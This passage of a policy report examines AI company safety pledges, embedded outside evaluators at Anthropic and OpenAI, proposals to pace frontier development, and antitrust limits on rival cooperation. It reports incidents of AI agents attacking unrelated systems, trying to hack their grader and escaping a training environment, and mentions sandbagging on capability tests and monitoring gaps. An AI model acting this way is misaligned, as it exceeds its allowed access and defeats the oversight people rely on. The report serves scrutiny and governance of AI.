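Vague wording is the most common weakness, and it lets a company claim success whatever it does. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. The promise included no way to weigh the partnerships against the encryption. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks are also vague about major steps such as pausing development. They use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" and do not make clear who has the final say.

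Deadlines are easier to check, but companies miss them too. Sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and its later framework is dated August 20, 2025, six months late. All three remained signatories because the commitments have no procedure for removing a company.

A company can also rewrite its rules before they become inconvenient. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. Many of the changes may have been sensible, because nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for the models of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0, of February 2026, went further and replaced binding promises, including those on when to consider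 a pause, with industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

The companies have a serious argument for this change, because in a Stag Hunt it is reasonable to promise caution only if others are cautious too. But in the Seoul commitments, companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they cannot control, whatever their rivals do, and a framework without that promise is hard to reconcile with those commitments. A conditional promise also needs someone to establish whether the condition holds, and no company has named anyone to do this. Some companies go further in their frameworks and measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together without any company breaking its own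 rules.

Companies have less reason to avoid all these failures because they face no penalty. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights under the 2023 White House commitments, and the government did not penalize them. After the government changed hands in January 2025, the new president revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The companies' promises formally survived, but officials in Washington had even less reason to follow up on them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the underlying problem as circular: companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results, and never have to justify their decisions to anyone else.

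### From promise to law

Defenders of voluntary promises reply that these were only a first step, and that the frameworks companies wrote under them became the basis of law. Much of this is true. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 also requires frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar aims. Legislators could demand such frameworks more easily because several companies had already written them.

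The promises probably influenced what the laws contain more than whether they exist. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first of these pledges, and California's legislature passed its tougher bill in August 2024, before most of the Seoul signatories had published anything.

Promises may have taken the place of federal law in the United States. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, but more than three years later Congress has passed no such law. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a stopgap for legislation that President Trump opposes, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that companies were weakening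 their pledges before governments had a durable alternative.

Where laws exist, they have clear advantages over voluntary promises, and incident reporting is the best example. In its answers for the *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. SB 53 requires it to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days regardless. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, and both laws allow only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity, and requires a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

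But the American definitions are narrow. Most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so a similar event might be reportable only if it fell into that last category.

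The laws also inherit some of the promises' weaknesses. California's SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also avoid a violation by removing a commitment, such as a promise to pause. The law does require developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, so the public can at least see when a company weakens a commitment. Requiring minimum contents for frameworks would do more, and the EU code comes closer to that. But its signatories send their frameworks to officials, and the public may never see them. Mistral, for instance, may have given the AI Office a framework that it has not published.

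Legal deadlines seem to move companies. As American and European deadlines approached in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, the Future of Life Institute reports. They did so because the law required such documents. Four of the five also weakened their most demanding promise, the pledge to pause, because no law required them to keep it.

### The next dates to check

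The September accord had no deadlines at first, but on December 3, 2026, the signatories agreed on some with the president's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is one of the six signatories.

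This is a better promise than the original because outsiders can check it within weeks. It is still voluntary, and it sets no deadline for the auditors' findings, so a company could hire an auditor in December and receive no report for years. Companies could also satisfy it without doing anything new. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access before these deadlines existed and may count them as auditors. Meta is a better test because the Future of Life Institute was still urging it in July to set up audits of its safety framework. On January 1, anyone scoring the six companies can look for the auditor's name, any financial ties to the company, a published scope that includes the company's most capable model, and a date for the first report.

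## Letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies

A company can keep its promise by hiring an auditor by the end of December, even if the auditor sees only public information. Published documents also reveal too little. A rival can read Anthropic's safety framework without learning how fast Anthropic's next model is improving. Companies and governments are unlikely to hold back unless they can see that others are doing the same. But the evidence they need, such as test results for unreleased models, is also what a company least wants its competitors to have.

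Embedded evaluators get around this problem by examining the confidential evidence and publishing a judgement, so that a rival can learn the conclusion without seeing the secrets. In the September essay, Amodei asked every frontier company to admit a team that would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

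### Why testing the finished model is too late

Outside testers have usually worked on a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing misses some of the worst dangers. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and in that time a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training. Safety also depends on whether the company monitors its agents and how it responds to warnings, which no test of the model can show. Apollo points out that the summer's break-ins arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught them.

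### The bank examiner as a model

Financial regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and both Amodei and Anthropic cite this as a precedent. The comparison is only partly right, because the law guarantees bank examiners access, so a bank cannot pick or dismiss them, and the regulator can order the bank to change. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, the evaluator working there.

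METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners normally can't do. Bank regulators keep most examination findings confidential but can act on them directly. An evaluator that can't order changes has to rely on publicity, so the rules on redaction matter much more in AI than in banking.

### The two arrangements in force

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors.

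| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its first assessment | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| What evaluators may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | What each assessment needs, within an agreed scope |
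| How long it lasts | No announced end | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Who controls publication | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories that it defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Where a bad finding goes | METR's public report | A public report and, for Transluce, an unredacted copy to a board committee |

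Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six people at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can redact customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted material.

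OpenAI gave each evaluator a separate subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will review the quality of those tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

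Some of OpenAI's terms limit what the public can learn. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise in such models. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo Research would need either the computer logs or OpenAI's formal confirmation before it could report this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

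The pilot falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 12 Altman called giving evaluators employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may well satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cites, but not Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and deeper access in early 2027. If access has not widened by the spring, it will be fair to say OpenAI broke the pledge.

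### What the first report could not show

METR published its first major result from inside Anthropic on November 5. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for 11 weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at twice its earlier rate, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

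Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason, but such a report has to convince those same developers if it is to support mutual restraint, and the redactions leave them to take METR's word for its conclusions.

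The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a far broader range than the categories it announced in October. METR began the work two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR's next report will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps to the categories it announced.

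Even so, METR found something in Anthropic's confidential report that an outsider could not have found. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version of the same report, Anthropic was less sure and called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from one of the confidential figures that the factor was 1.97, so the public statement could be honest and still round in the company's favour. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

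### What companies changed afterwards

There are few recorded cases of outside evaluators changing a company's behaviour. In May 2026, before employee-like access began, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It also recommended using indicators that give earlier warning, and the confidential August report contained at least one. Better reporting is a smaller change than safer models, and Anthropic may have planned to add the indicator anyway.

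In October METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models. This is the best result so far because a company changed what it does, although the summer's break-ins alone gave OpenAI enough reason to tighten its monitoring. No company has publicly said that it delayed or cancelled a model because of an embedded evaluator's finding.

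### Companies that have not followed

Google, Meta and xAI seem not to have announced employee-like access for any outside evaluator by early December 2026. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", but Constantin reports no matching promise. The auditors promised under the White House accord could work with much less access than METR has. No Chinese developer appears to have let in embedded evaluators either.

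This gives rivals only partial reassurance about each other. Google can read METR's findings about Anthropic, but Anthropic gets nothing comparable about Google. A Chinese company would probably also want an evaluator that its own government trusts, and the US government would have to decide whether to believe that evaluator.

Companies that are reluctant to let outside evaluators work inside them could start with a more limited arrangement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and see how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies kept more control than Anthropic has now, but the exercise covered whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be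 repeated.

### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators can become too close to the companies they assess, which scholars of regulation call capture. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standards that accountants must meet.

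METR's published criticisms are some evidence against capture. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and disputed whether Anthropic had stayed below a threshold. But in both reviews it accepted the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low, which may have been correct. Evaluators will face a harder test of their independence when they believe that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

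Money creates other conflicts. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious one by refusing payment, so others have to fund them. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic has also chosen a much larger evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers could hurt its sales. OpenAI reportedly considered buying another evaluator, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

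Anthropic has proposed stricter rules than these. According to The Decoder, its plan for federal legislation would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would create a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent developers from picking the most lenient one, known as "evaluator shopping". Accenture might not qualify under the rule on financial ties. Assignment by a third party would also remove a weakness in both current arrangements, in which the company chooses who examines it.

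However, an assignment system needs a pool of qualified people, and they are scarce. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic amounted to roughly half a year's work by one person. METR also works at OpenAI, so the same team can compare two rivals by the same standard, but any blind spot in its methods would affect its evaluations of both. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Funders who want more evaluators should therefore expect to pay for their security as well as their salaries.

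### Access that a company can take back

Anthropic and OpenAI both granted access voluntarily, and no law prevents them from ending it. An evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to soften this year's report, even if nobody threatens to end the access. A company is also most likely to regret granting access when the evaluator has found something serious.

Legislation would solve most of this. Anthropic called for mandatory independent evaluation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's November essay lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among five elements that a federal AI law should have. A law could give evaluators a right of entry. It could also name the agency that must act on their findings, because a company could otherwise let evaluators in and ignore them.

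Until there is such a law, contracts can let the public see when a company withdraws an evaluator's access. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Neither right gives rivals advance warning that access will end. A company could promise several months' public notice before it removes an evaluator, so that rivals that had slowed down because of the evaluator's reports would have time to reconsider.

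## Agreeing on the pace of AI development

Embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps to a limit on how fast it develops AI, once someone has set one. In the second half of 2026, employees and chief executives of the leading companies argued publicly for setting a limit. By early December they had proposed several kinds but had not agreed on one. Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back some training on their own, though forecasters expected Anthropic's delay to make very little difference.

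### What the employees asked for

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and a later one had 1,386. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The request is modest because it includes no limit or date, and companies could continue at full speed until somebody decided to use the tools.

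The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, as well as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They signed as employees, so no company took on an obligation.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In a Stag Hunt, a company has reason to be careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too, so private worry is not enough. A confidential poll inside each company could find the same worries and change nothing, because the rival would never see the result. A public statement can change what each company expects, but that would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each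 company does better by racing whatever its rival does.

### The incident that changed minds

In the summer's break-ins, now called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance, as Amodei recounts in the September essay. The attacks injured nobody and did little economic damage.

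Amodei nevertheless urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to them, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay's other reason for slowing down, which is easier to check, was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Evidence for this came in November, when METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

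In 2023, Amodei saw little point in slowing down AI development, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks by AI. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now use the extra time to study these behaviors. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The measures that companies have since proposed can be judged by whether they would gain that much time.

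### A plan in which one step binds one company

Amodei's plan of September 12 has three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

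Only the first step, admitting evaluators, is binding, and only on Anthropic, which promised to take it regardless of what its rivals did. That step does not slow development. The steps that would slow it depend on the consent of competitors and foreign governments.

In the November essay, Amodei developed the plan into an outline for US legislation with five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a rule for pacing the most advanced models. The law would let the government block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release. Congress has not passed such a law.

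### How the other companies responded

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked why the heads of the leading companies did not meet and work out a joint plan. He replied, "I think that will happen", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Altman also said that the industry should not push capabilities much further without progress on monitoring and alignment. He and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's essay when it came out. Musk was not purely a rival, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

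Google and Meta seem not to have replied to the essay directly. Both signed the White House accord later that month. At the ceremony, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke about auditing, controls and public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord does not limit the pace of development, so their signatures are weak evidence that either company would accept a limit. Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body is better evidence that Google would, because it allows for an industry-wide slowdown.

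In October, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn that pacing is difficult and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method is even harder. The companies do not appear to have announced an agreement by early December.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They propose basing the first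 threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without a threshold, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its commitment.

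### What a limit could apply to

Rivals need to be able to measure a limit on AI development in the same way, and a company should not be able to meet it on paper while continuing as before. Each of the main candidate limits is weak on at least one of these points.

| What to limit | How to measure it | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the operations, or check chips and running time | Use better methods, or split the work between sites |
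| Release dates | Watch for the launch | Keep using the model inside the company |
| Use of AI in AI research | Register each model and inspect records of its use | Describe capability research as safety work |
| Capability relative to people | Give every model the same test | Score badly on purpose, or add abilities that the test misses |

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Researchers commonly estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could check a company's figure against the number of chips it used and how long they ran. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed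 cap would allow more capable models every year.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, favours a cap on the computing power that a company uses for AI research and development. The group prefers this to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A cap doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe, which the science of risk assessment cannot yet settle. It would also cover the experiments that lead to better training methods. However, inspectors would have to tell research apart from service to customers, which may run on the same chips.

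**Release dates** are the easiest to check and probably the least useful. A company that postpones a launch can still use the unreleased AI model to build its successor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, long secrecy before release also makes pacing harder to sustain, because rivals cannot see who has moved ahead.

Amodei suggests **a waiting period** of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company should not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

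An auditor could check part of this with the method in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, and the wait before internal deployment would begin that day. Any later change to the model would alter the fingerprint, so a developer could not register one version and then use another. During the wait, employees could use the registered version only for safety testing. They could continue to train it, because a ban on further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and the auditor could make exceptions in an emergency.

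The fingerprint shows which model the developer registered and when, but not what employees did with it afterwards. To check that, an auditor would need records of the model's use and enough expertise to recognise capability research labelled as something else. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this if their access covers unreleased models.

**Capability relative to people** is the hardest to define. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, so rivals can begin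 to compare theirs.

Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and does not require a human or automated grader. But models break text into tokens in different ways, so a fair comparison would have to adjust for that, and a model that saw the test text in training would score too well. A company could also make its system more capable by giving it tools, more time to reason or many copies of itself, without changing the underlying model's perplexity. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident involved a group of agents acting together, an ability that this score could miss. Perplexity is also little help in comparing a model with people, since language models already predict text better than humans do. It could be one trigger for closer examination, but it would be a poor limit on its own.

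### How much time the first measures buy

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the November essay in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

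The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Its forecasters use a simulation in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. They compare when capabilities arrive with and without the delay, and take the median across a wide range of possible outcomes. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining waits. Whatever Anthropic's researchers discover by January can go into the delayed run, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

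Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. The table compares its results with those of Lifland, who assumed that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid automation.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
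|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

A wait applies to each new model, so it can delay superintelligence by more than the length of one wait. But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

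These figures agree partly because they come from one simulation, and they depend on how close AI research is to full automation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Readers who find that implausible have reason to doubt the exact numbers. The simulation also measures only when capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, the delay could bring far more benefit than three days of slower progress.

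OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. If the account is accurate, OpenAI also changed its behaviour, but it would have had good reason to stop and repair its security even if nobody had proposed pacing. Anthropic's delay is a somewhat better example because no incident forced it. Neither company made its restraint depend on a rival doing the same, so these were parallel decisions and not yet cooperation.

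### Would China catch up?

Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, and a delay of one or two years would use up all of it. The measures that American companies can take alone without losing their lead are therefore much smaller than the ones Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

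Amodei proposes to lengthen the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. The November essay supports three bills for this purpose, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project doubts that this is enough. It thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any plausible American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. It would pause AI research at once to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

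Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the technology's benefits. The disagreement is largely about how long safety research needs. Chip restrictions and a common American limit might provide enough time if the research needs a year, but if it needs five, no American limit can work without China. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who signed the July statement, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together.

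### Who gains, and who pays?

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A limit could protect the companies already in front. Tests, audits and waiting periods are a relatively greater burden for small developers than for large ones, and a ban on models above a threshold would affect anyone hoping to overtake the leaders. But a limit that applies only at the frontier also gives followers time to catch up, so its effect on competition depends on where the threshold is set. The waiting-period proposal by annawang covers only models above a minimum capability, which would exempt most small developers.

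Some of Amodei's positions count against the charge of self-interest. According to Mowshowitz, the November essay opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and says that obeying the law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would probably ask for both the limit on state laws and the shield from lawsuits.

Others dismiss the promises as marketing. Basu summed up the White House accord as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The estimates of two to three days and 37 days give this criticism considerable support.

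The best reply is that delaying a training run costs money, unlike making a statement, so a company that wanted only good publicity could have stopped at the essay. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has sometimes accepted a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes hasn't. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for when it originally meant to start the run. METR, which already works inside the company, could check the original schedule, the actual start date and what Anthropic did to improve security in between.

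## Staying within competition law when rivals cooperate

Anthropic was free to delay its own training run by six weeks, but an agreement with OpenAI that both would wait that long might have been illegal. In the US, where competition law is called antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to produce less is a standard example.

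The rule protects buyers. Suppose two developers could each release a better model in March but agree to wait until September. Without the agreement, either would have risked losing customers by waiting. If 10 million subscribers would each have gained $5 a month from the better model, the delay costs them $300 million. Buyers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their loss, here $900 million, and can demand the whole sum from either developer.

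A good motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The US Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that companies cannot justify an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The usual argument for pacing AI development, that racing makes AI unsafe, is of this kind.

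The features that would make a private agreement on the pace of AI development effective also make it harder to defend in court. This applies to both of the games that may describe the AI industry. In a Stag Hunt, companies need assurance that their rivals will be careful, but a court may treat an exchange of assurances as evidence of an illegal agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies need a penalty for rushing, but rivals who punish each other for producing too much are acting as a cartel.

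### Two tests and four kinds of cooperation

US courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", meaning regardless of the companies' reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. If neither side has won by then, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. A safer model that customers prefer counts as a benefit, but protecting people who never buy the model, which is a main purpose of pacing, is much harder to count as one.

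No court seems to have applied these tests to cooperation on AI safety, so the table below is a prediction from older cases.

| What rivals agree to do | Likely test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a vulnerability | Rule of reason | Low, if the warning leaves out business plans |
| Use the same safety test | Rule of reason | Low, if each company decides alone how to act on the result |
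| Delay releases together | Possibly illegal in itself | High |
| Cap the capability of their models | Possibly illegal in itself | High, and it lasts as long as the cap |

Warnings are the easiest form of cooperation to keep within competition law, because they do not restrict what anyone sells. In 2014 the two US federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members may use a warning also help reduce the legal risk. A warning about a dangerous new capability carries more risk, because it can give other companies a clue about when a competitor may launch.

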